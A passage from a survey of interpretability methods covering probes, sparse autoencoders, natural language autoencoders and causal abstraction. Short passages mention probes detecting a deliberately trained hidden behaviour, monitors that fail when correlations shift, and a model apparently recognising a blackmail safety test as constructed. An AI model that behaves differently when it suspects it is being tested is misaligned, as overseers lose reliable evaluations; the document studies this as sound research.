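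Information that a probe can read out may not come from training. A probe can find a token's position even in an untrained transformer, so its success on a trained network should be compared with its success on one with random weights. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. Each layer of these networks applies the same filters to many small patches of its input. The researchers trained a linear decoder to reconstruct a patch from the layer's output, then gave the layer random weights and trained a new decoder on the same patches.

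Trained layers usually gave a slightly lower R² than random ones. Averaged over layers, the difference (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 to +0.039 and was negative in 10 of 13 models. Three of those ten differences were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which Spiridonov and colleagues regard as too small to interpret. A high R² in a trained layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer learned to preserve its input, since a random layer of the same shape often has an equally high R².

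A small difference can also result from larger changes that cancel out. In ResNet50, a widely used classifier, R² was only 0.003 lower for the fully trained layer than for the random layer. The researchers copied one property of the trained weights at a time into the random layer. Copying the directions the trained filters respond to raised R² by 0.035, copying their relative strengths lowered it by 0.021, and copying how often each unit is active lowered it by 0.022.

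They also tested whether decoder strength mattered. Where a layer reduced its input to fewer dimensions, larger decoders kept recovering more, so the R² values are only lower bounds. But the sign of the difference between trained and random weights stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases, which suggests that comparisons between networks are more reliable than the absolute values.

### Readable but not used

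None of these controls tests whether the network uses the information. A vector may contain information that is left over from earlier steps or useful for some other task. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer about whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the hidden states at that point could predict nearly every property of the scene almost perfectly, including the colours and number of objects that the question didn't mention. The answer carries at most one bit, so most of what the probes found could not have been needed for it.

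Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching in a vision transformer. This type of network cuts an image into square patches and gives each patch its own token. It also has one extra token, called CLS, which is used to produce the final answer. They trained a 12-layer network to count between one and ten black shapes on an empty background, which it did without errors.

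To find out which tokens mattered, they patched activation vectors between an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token.

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Middle | Low | Yes |
| Shape | Final | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | About 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | High | Yes |

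The first row is the most surprising. The researchers took the vector of the shape that was in both images and copied it from the two-shape image into the one-shape image. This didn't add or remove anything visible, but it changed the answer for the one-shape image from 1 to 2. The vector must therefore have contained information about the rest of the two-shape image, although a probe could hardly read the count from it.

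Huang and Chang suggest that attention gathers the count from the shape tokens in the middle layers and writes it to the CLS token. On their account, this transfer has finished by the final layers, so the shape tokens still contain the count but the network no longer reads it from them. It cannot do so after the last attention step, because it takes its answer from the CLS token alone. The CLS token's own vector may have no effect in the middle layers because later layers keep adding to it. If so, the third row shows information that the network later replaces or outweighs, rather than information it ignores. The researchers describe their account as preliminary.

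The low probe accuracy in the middle layers also needs some caution, because each probe had only 750 training images for vectors with 768 entries and used one token at a time. The same amount of data was enough for the CLS token, so the count is at least much harder to read from a shape token. The count in a shape token also seems imprecise. When the original image had three shapes and the altered one had only the rectangle, patching the rectangle's vector changed the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

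### A robot's sense of progress

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe trained on an early layer predicted how much of a task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, with an R² of 0.95.

They then changed the instruction without changing the images, for example from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there. The images showed no progress on the new task, but the probe's predictions hardly changed, so they seem to have depended on the images alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish weak decodability, where a probe works on inputs like those it was trained on, from strong decodability, where it also responds correctly when someone changes the relevant facts. A new probe on a later layer, trained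 with examples of swapped instructions, did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33.

Finally, they tried to make the model act as if it were further along in the task. If w is the list of the probe's weights, adding a suitable multiple of w to h changes the probe's reading by any chosen amount. They used this to shift the reading by a fifth of the task. The readings of probes on later layers didn't change, and the robot's actions didn't move closer to those of a later stage.

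This is good evidence that the direction the probe reads is not a way to control the robot, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use progress at all. The direction a probe uses to read a feature can differ greatly from the direction in which the network writes it, and the edit used the probe's direction. The model might also store copies of the information elsewhere.

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two models that have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Removing one direction associated with the generation pathway made the models worse at spatial puzzles in plain text but had much less effect on logic puzzles. Probes could also read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing directions there damaged performance in general. So the readable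 information there didn't provide a way to change spatial reasoning selectively. Because the damage was broad, the experiment also doesn't show whether the models use that information.

### What a positive result supports

A successful probe shows that probes of that kind can extract a property from one layer's vectors, on inputs like those in the test. That is enough for some purposes. For privacy, the results of Fedzechkina and colleagues are worrying whether or not the models use the information, because an outsider could extract it in the same way. Monitoring also needs only a reliable correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes that detected when researchers had triggered a hidden bad behaviour they had deliberately trained into a model, scoring over 0.99 out of 1. But a monitor can fail when the correlation no longer holds,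 as the robot probe did when the instruction changed.

Stronger claims need further evidence. To show that the probe didn't just memorise the labels, a researcher needs to use a control task or measure the description length. To attribute the information to training, they need to compare the network with one that has random weights. Neither check shows that the network uses the information, so they also have to change the vectors and observe the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a probe's success as a source of hypotheses for such experiments.

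### What a negative result supports

In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) distinguish three possible reasons why a probe fails. The vectors may lack the information, the probe may be too weak to extract it, or the sample may be too small to reveal it. They recommend calculating the smallest effect that the experiment could have detected before interpreting a failure.

In their own example, Su and Zhang tested whether vectors from video of drones reveal how fast the drones are approaching or receding. The highest correlation between the probe's predictions and the true speed was 0.08. This does not clearly show that the information is absent, because the recordings came in groups that were not independent of one another, and the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more. To check this limit, they added artificial signals of known strength to the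 vectors. The test detected strong enough signals in directions the probe could read, but missed signals at right angles to those directions.

If a linear probe fails on a large enough sample, that is evidence that the property isn't linearly readable from that layer. The network may still encode the property and use it. For example, the GRU reversed every list correctly, even though linear probes often missed the first number.

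## Can the contents of a code be listed without labels?

A probe needs labels, so it can only find properties that a researcher has already thought of. Other methods start from the activation vectors alone. Older methods rank directions by how much the vectors vary along them, or compare networks by how similar their vectors are. Newer methods split each vector into parts from a learned list or describe the vector in words.

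### Large patterns and small ones

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Representational similarity analysis makes a table of how similar a network's vectors are for every pair of inputs, then correlates that table with another network's. In both methods, the features with the most variance dominate the result.

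Suppose a layer has two units and computes two independent yes-or-no features. The first unit outputs 3 or −3 depending on an easy feature, and the second outputs 1 or −1 depending on a hard one. The next layer can read both features without error, but the units' variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variation. With the dot product as the similarity measure, this network's table of similarities between inputs has a correlation of 0.99 with the table from a network that computes only the easy feature, and 0.11 with the table from a network that computes only the hard one.

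Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that training produces this kind of imbalance. The small network described earlier, in which an easy feature accounted for over half of the variance and a hard one for about 5%, comes from this paper. The easy output copied one of the network's 32 on–off inputs, and the hard output was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were on. The first two principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature but showed almost nothing of the hard one. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

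One cause is the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and features they learn early take up more variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

The other cause is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute exclusive-or from "at least one is on" and "not both are on", or from "only the first is on" and "only the second is on".

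| Inputs | At least one, not both | Only first, only second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 1 | 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 1 | 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 | 0 |

The first code doesn't distinguish 1 0 from 0 1, and the second doesn't distinguish 0 0 from 1 1, so no function can convert either into the other. Some of the variance in such codes comes from the intermediate steps, and researchers who look only for the final answer will miss it. The gap disappeared only when Lampinen and colleagues both counted all the variance that came from the relevant inputs and trained the hard feature first.

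The same two codes can mislead similarity analysis, which here compares the squared distances between the six pairs of inputs in each code. In the first code, 0 0 and 1 1 are furthest apart and 1 0 and 0 1 coincide. In the second, it is the other way round. The other four pairs have the same distance in both. The two sets of distances therefore have a correlation of −1, although both networks compute exclusive-or. A network that copies its two inputs has a correlation of 0 with each, so by this measure it is more similar to both of them than they are to each other. Lampinen and colleagues also found that networks trained on several hard tasks looked less similar to other networks trained on exactly the same tasks than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

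Ignoring size is a poor remedy. A network with two outputs depends on only two directions in its last hidden layer, so most of the small patterns there don't affect its answers. A method that gave every pattern equal weight would make the hard feature difficult to find among them. The bias appears in several architectures, including transformers, but some combinations of task, architecture and training method weaken or reverse it.

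Homomorphic encryption may leave no visible pattern to rank. For example, the numbers 3 and 4 can be hidden by adding the secret random digits 5 and 6 and keeping only the last digit of each result, which gives 8 and 0. On their own, 8 and 0 are random and carry no information about 3 or 4. Someone who doesn't know the secret digits can still add 8 and 0 to get 8. Subtracting 1, the last digit of 5 + 6, then gives 7, the sum of 3 and 4. Full schemes can carry out any series of additions and multiplications on hidden numbers.

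Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can do systematic, compositional computation on codes with no visible structure. They suggest that the resources needed to compute on such codes may be one practical pressure pushing networks towards simpler ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis can find at most as many directions as a layer has units, and the directions must all be at right angles to each other. A network that stores features in superposition uses more directions than the layer has units, so they cannot all be at right angles. Sparse autoencoders therefore learn a much longer list of directions, only a few of which are active for any one input.

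In the form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the calculation has two steps:

z = σ(E h + c)

ĥ = D z + b

The matrix E reads the activation vector h, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero, which leaves a list z of m strengths. The m columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and this report of z through D gives a reconstruction ĥ. The vectors b and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

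‖h − ĥ‖² + α·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and α sets the balance between them. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

This objective doesn't require the entries to mean anything to a person. Researchers name an entry afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active, or have a language model do so. The objective is also still biased towards large patterns. A feature that accounts for 5% of the variance can reduce the error by only about that much, so a small dictionary may leave it out even if the network depends on it.

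### Do the entries match the network's own features?

If a network has one definite set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same vectors should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible, and counted an entry as shared if its reading weights and its writing weights each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

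For a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their roughly 33,000 entries. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared only 30% of them.

Some of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description of it predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, yet the closest entry in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to something else. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the vectors, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

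The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, one broad entry often splits into several narrow ones. For example, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate entries for its letters, its digits and encoded plain text. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for GPT-2 Small by moving entries from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of these entries improved the reconstruction, so they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. One such entry, for the phrase "make sure", had no similar entry in the smaller dictionary.

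Other entries in the larger dictionaries were combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. These parts resembled the entries of smaller dictionaries. But the autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, which means that many entries contain something that their parts leave out.

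The penalty favours entries for combinations of features. Suppose blue and square have perpendicular directions of length 1. With separate entries, a blue square needs two strengths of 1, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" entry reconstructs the vector just as well with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with room for nine entries will therefore tend to list the nine coloured shapes instead of the six basic features, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

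### Unstable entries in stable subspaces

An entry that does not reappear might be one of several equally good ways to describe the same thing. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct every point with positive strengths, but so can three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions in the two sets have a cosine of only 0.5. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore find no shared entries, although both sets describe the same circle.

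To look for this effect, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders with 16,384 entries each on a middle layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared in the other 95. About half the entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is compatible with the 30% for Llama, because the dictionary here was smaller and the matching rule was looser.

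Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones. Unstable entries were active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Judging by their descriptions, many of the unstable entries responded to fragments of words. The descriptions mentioned "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable entries.

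Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared in another run, but the main directions among the unstable entries from one run described those from another almost as well as that run's own main directions did. The unstable entries occupied a space with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for the stable entries. This shared subspace is still a large part of the layer, which makes the overlap between runs less striking. The researchers also made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace can make entries unstable, but not that it accounts for every unstable entry in a real model.

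The unstable share also depends on the design of the autoencoder. When Gerasimov and colleagues used the penalty instead of TopK, with about the same number of active entries, the unstable share fell from 9.8% to 0.3%. But the dictionary also explained less of the variance, 83% instead of 89%.

They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the entries were stable, but written descriptions of them could still score highly. An entry with a convincing description may therefore reflect nothing the network learned, just as a probe can succeed on an untrained network.

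### When is a dictionary unique?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a network has one natural set of features. The same three researchers derived the bounds on how many features a vector can hold. Their new theorem has four conditions:

1. Every activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength that is zero or positive.
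2. No input has more than K active features.
3. The directions are different enough that the vector determines which features are active and how strongly.
4. Every set of K features occurs together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely enough to fill the K-dimensional space they span.

If these conditions hold, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K active entries per input. A smaller dictionary must use at least 2K entries for some inputs. A dictionary with the same number of entries and the same K can differ only in the order of its entries.

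The coloured shapes show why the fourth condition is important. If the vector for a blue square is always exactly blue + square, a single direction can represent it, and nine entries can describe every object with only one active at a time. The six basic features are then not the most economical description. If the strengths of blue and square vary independently, the vectors for blue squares fill part of a plane, which a single direction can't cover. But the condition also requires blue and green to occur together, which never happens if every object has one colour.

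Real activations almost certainly fail this condition. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 active features from 1,000, but many of these combinations can't occur because some features exclude or imply others, as "dog" implies "animal". The first condition is also doubtful, since some features lie on curves. Peng and colleagues reply that a curve can arise from several ordinary features whose strengths are correlated. They found small sets of features that reproduced the curves for dates and colours in the models they studied.

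Their second theorem is closer to practice. It covers dictionaries that are too small and reconstruct the vectors only approximately. Instead of every combination, it requires that any feature sometimes occurs without any other given feature. It still assumes that the vectors are sums of features, that exactly K are active each time, that the dictionary uses the same K, and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. A dictionary with m entries then approximately recovers feature i if

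pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i is active, T(m) is the sum of these frequencies for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more features, starting with the most common.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary of 10,000 entries is guaranteed to recover only 100 features, give or take a constant factor. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and report that simulated dictionaries recover far more.

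A third theorem covers cases where one feature implies another. Suppose there are features for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with one entry will learn a mixture that is active for every pet. With two entries, it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no entry is active for all pets and the broad feature seems to have split. With three, it can again have an entry for all pets, alongside those for dogs and cats. The theorem guarantees only that some entry is active at the right times. The entry's direction is not unique, because part of the pet direction can move into the dog and cat entries without changing the sum.

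### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components from the same collections overlapped by at most 15%, and usually by about 1%.

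They also tested for broad features that disappear and return. An entry for words starting with "a" was reliable in small dictionaries, split into "ab", "ap" and so on in medium ones, and became reliable again in the largest. But the splitting disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active entries as the largest. Some of the reported splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active entries.

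This is good evidence that dictionaries share a core of common features. It is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results, because the 70% refers to the entries of a small dictionary and the 30% to all the entries of a very large one, including many rare features. The theory predicts that rare features will be the least reliable. The results are weaker evidence that the network has a unique set of features, since dictionaries could share a core even if it doesn't. The tests also covered only embedding models, and Peng and colleagues describe the internal layers of language models as a natural next step.

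An autoencoder can also impose some of the structure it finds. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that the overlap between two entries matters only to the extent that both are active at once. If an autoencoder reads and writes with the same unit-length vectors and has no constant term, training pushes entries that are often active together towards right angles. If the network's own directions for "Christmas" and "December" overlap, as Vompa suggested they might, such an autoencoder could learn directions for them that overlap less. Autoencoders with fewer restrictions can keep helpful overlaps.

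### Features without binding

Even a perfect list of features can leave out how the features are related. If the active entries are blue, green, square and circle, the list doesn't show which colour goes with which shape, which is the same binding problem that a plain sum has. Entries for "blue square" and "green circle" would record the binding, but the list would not show that "blue square" and "blue circle" share a colour. This is the same problem as with the two Johns.

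Sentences raise the same difficulty. An autoencoder trained without labels might learn entries such as "actor as subject", like those Zhang and McCoy built from a tensor product, but the entries would be separate items in a list. Someone would have to discover that "actor as subject" shares a filler with "actor as object" and a role with "chef as subject".

In a transformer, a list of the contents of the vector for the token "France" might include "France" and the tag "first pair". This list is useful, but it leaves out what later layers do with the tag. Attention compares it with the tag on a person, and the binding between the person and the country depends on that comparison.

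### Descriptions in words

A sentence can express binding, because "the actor sees the chef" differs from "the chef sees the actor". Natural language autoencoders, introduced by researchers at Anthropic, replace the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average of

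‖h − R(t)‖²

where t is the description of h and R(t) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from it.

This objective doesn't require readable English either, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each vector. A further penalty limits how far the verbalizer can move from its initial style. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the vectors after the first stage and 60–80% after full training. The experiments covered one layer in each of three Claude models.

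### How good are the descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked whether the descriptions contained facts the vectors should hold, such as a user's occupation when the text implied it. Scores on all five tests improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. Claude Opus 4.6's score on one test rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests are better for comparing versions of the method than for showing that it finds anything new.

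They also checked whether the verbalizer was hiding information in odd word choices. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or reordering their points made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to depend mostly on what the words mean.

Many of the specific claims were false, and training did not reduce their number. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a particular source that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

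These checks apply only to claims about the text, and claims about what the model is "thinking" are harder to verify. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic.

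In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that this doesn't establish a belief about being tested, because a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would respond to the same changes. More broadly, they argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the vector. A description can do that without correctly stating what the vector represents.

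The design of the reconstructor strengthens this objection. It starts as a copy of the model's own early layers, so if the description repeated the original text, the reconstructor could largely recompute the vector. The reconstruction would be accurate, but the description would not show which parts of the text the vector encodes. The verbalizer raises a related problem because it is a full language model and therefore a powerful probe. It may derive information from the vector that the original model never computes.

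Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also check descriptions by means other than reconstruction. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This gave the researchers a hypothesis they could check against the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

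Researchers have barely tested whether the descriptions get binding right. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence from word analogies that the mapping from vectors to words has compositional structure. This is encouraging, but word analogies don't show that a description can keep track of who did what to whom.

### Does better reconstruction mean better descriptions?

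Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open model. They first looked for information that the model has but can't easily report, by asking it for the native language of an essay's author, the age group of a blogger and the period when a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activation vectors than when it read the text. This is better evidence than the earlier tests that the descriptions add value, though the result depends on the model being fairly weak. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

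Another test measured whether descriptions of a model's vectors could be used to explain its mistakes. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, a second model read a description of its vector at the mark and judged whether the mark had caused the error. The researchers could check this judgment because they had also run the question without the mark. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped, possibly because the vectors contain little information about what Qwen3-8B would have done without the mark.

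Some of the changes did help elsewhere. Giving the verbalizer vectors from many layers made it better at finding information that was clearest in early ones. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate. When the researchers did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

On two tests, identifying a book's period and naming the method behind a mathematical answer, scores rose early in training and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help to rebuild the vector gradually crowd out information that would be more useful to a person.

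## Does editing a representation show what it encodes?

A probe, a dictionary or a written description can identify information that the network never uses. Editing can give stronger evidence, because if changing part of an activation vector changes the output as a hypothesis predicts, the output must depend on that part. Edits to binding tags and to tensor product bindings usually had the predicted effect. But a researcher has to choose which part of the vector to change, and often trains a model to find it. That search can find a part whose edits have the predicted effect even when the hypothesis about how the network works is wrong.

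### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal version of the editing test. It checks whether a network behaves like a simpler algorithm when someone changes matching parts of both. The test has five steps:

1. Write down a candidate algorithm with at least one intermediate variable.
2. Choose an alignment map, which is a reversible function that turns the activation vector into a new list of numbers, and assign some of those numbers to the variable.
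3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable the value it has for the source.
4. Make the same change in the network. Apply the map to both activation vectors, copy the variable's numbers from the source to the base, undo the map and let the network finish.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

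For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of numbers and has to answer yes if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. For 5, 5, 2, 7, the answer is no because only the first pair matches. A candidate algorithm has two variables, P and Q. P is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and Q is the same for the second pair. The answer is yes if P = Q.

Suppose the network has two hidden units, h₁ = P + Q and h₂ = P − Q, and answers yes if h₁ is further from zero than h₂. Each unit mixes the two variables, but a linear map separates them:

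z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 = P

z₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2 = Q

To test P, copy z₁ from the source to the base.

| | Input | h | z | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5, 5, 2, 7 | (0, 2) | (1, −1) | no |
| Source | 3, 8, 4, 4 | (0, −2) | (−1, 1) | no |
| Base after the swap | | (−2, 0) | (−1, −1) | yes |

The algorithm also answers yes, because P is now −1 and Q was already −1. Every other swap works too, so the accuracy is 100%. Without the map, copying h₁ from the source leaves the base at (0, 2), and the answer stays no. Over all 16 combinations of P and Q in the base and the source, copying h₁ gives the right answer half the time, which is no better than guessing.

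In a real network nobody knows the map, so researchers usually train one. In distributed alignment search, a standard method, they freeze the network, choose how many numbers represent each variable, and adjust the map so that the swaps produce the algorithm's outputs as often as possible. They then measure the accuracy on new swaps. The map is usually a rotation, which assumes that the network stores each variable along its own set of directions.

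### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs have the same activation vector in any layer.
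- In every layer, each possible output has activation vectors that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map itself can contain the algorithm, so the network only has to be able to produce each answer. Each input has its own activation vector, which identifies the input. The map can therefore put the variable's value in one number and the rest of the information about the input in the others. After a swap, these numbers usually form a combination that no real input produces. Nothing determines which activation vector that combination should correspond to, so the map can assign it one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

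The theorem doesn't apply to the example network because the network keeps P and Q but discards the four numbers. A different algorithm stores the first number and makes all the comparisons later. Under that algorithm, if the base is 5, 5, 2, 7, copying the first number from 3, 8, 4, 4 should change the answer to yes, because neither pair is then equal, while copying it from 5, 8, 4, 4 should change nothing. But the network gives both sources the same activation vector, so no map can produce both results. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different vectors, if rounding is ignored.

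### Perfect scores on untrained models

A theorem about what maps exist doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them. To test whether they can be found, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then answers with the other person.

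With non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% on models of every size with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions. The maps may have worked anyway because each swap replaced half of the numbers with numbers from another sentence. Even when the variable had the same value in both sentences, the swap created a new combination of numbers, and the map could determine what that combination led to.

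Simpler maps became accurate as training went on. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was close to 100% accurate at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers also reached 100% later in training. A linear map came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This suggests that training made the variable easier to find. But the researchers say they can't formally justify treating this as support for linear representations. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

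They also tested small networks on a version of the task with two pairs, using lists of four numbers instead of single numbers. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

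For one algorithm, which stored the first item and made the comparisons later, accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. A map trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those same examples. The full training set was probably too large for a map of that size to memorise, so the limit seems to lie in the map rather than in the theorem.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm was right because they had trained the networks to use it. The task depends on three comparisons, A, B and C, and there are two equivalent ways to do it:

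(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

The first algorithm's intermediate variables are "A and B" and "B and C", and the second's are "B" and "A or C". The researchers trained some networks to hold the first pair in their second layer and others to hold the second pair, then tested both algorithms on each network.

| The network uses | Map | Accuracy for the first algorithm | Accuracy for the second algorithm |
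|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| Second algorithm | linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| Either | non-linear | close to 100% | close to 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm, but non-linear maps didn't. This was an easy case for linear maps, though, because training had put each variable in its own group of units.

Other networks may use codes that linear maps miss, as small recurrent networks seem to do when they store order by size. A researcher who allows only linear maps can therefore miss the real code, but one who allows any map will find whatever algorithm they propose. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and have no general solution to it. It closely resembles the dispute over how strong a probe should be. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and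 otherwise balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly continues "the man" with "is" and "the men" with "are". The model has an added neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output.

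Let g be the new neuron's activation, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Let n be the value along a direction that controls the verb, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Then (g, n) is (−1, −1) for "man", (1, −1) for "woman" and (1, 1) for "women".

We can now test the absurd hypothesis that the subject's gender controls the verb's number, with feminine subjects taking "are". Copying g alone from "woman" to "man" gives (1, −1), and the verb is still "is". But a linear map can change the coordinates to z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g.

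| | (g, n) | (z₁, z₂) | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: man | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | is |
| Source: woman | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | is |
| Base after copying z₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | are |

Undoing the map sets n to z₁ + z₂, so changing the gender neuron also changes the number. The edited vector is identical to the one for "women", so the model continues with "are". A swap in the other direction gives n = −3, and the model continues with "is". Gender appears to control the verb only because of the map.

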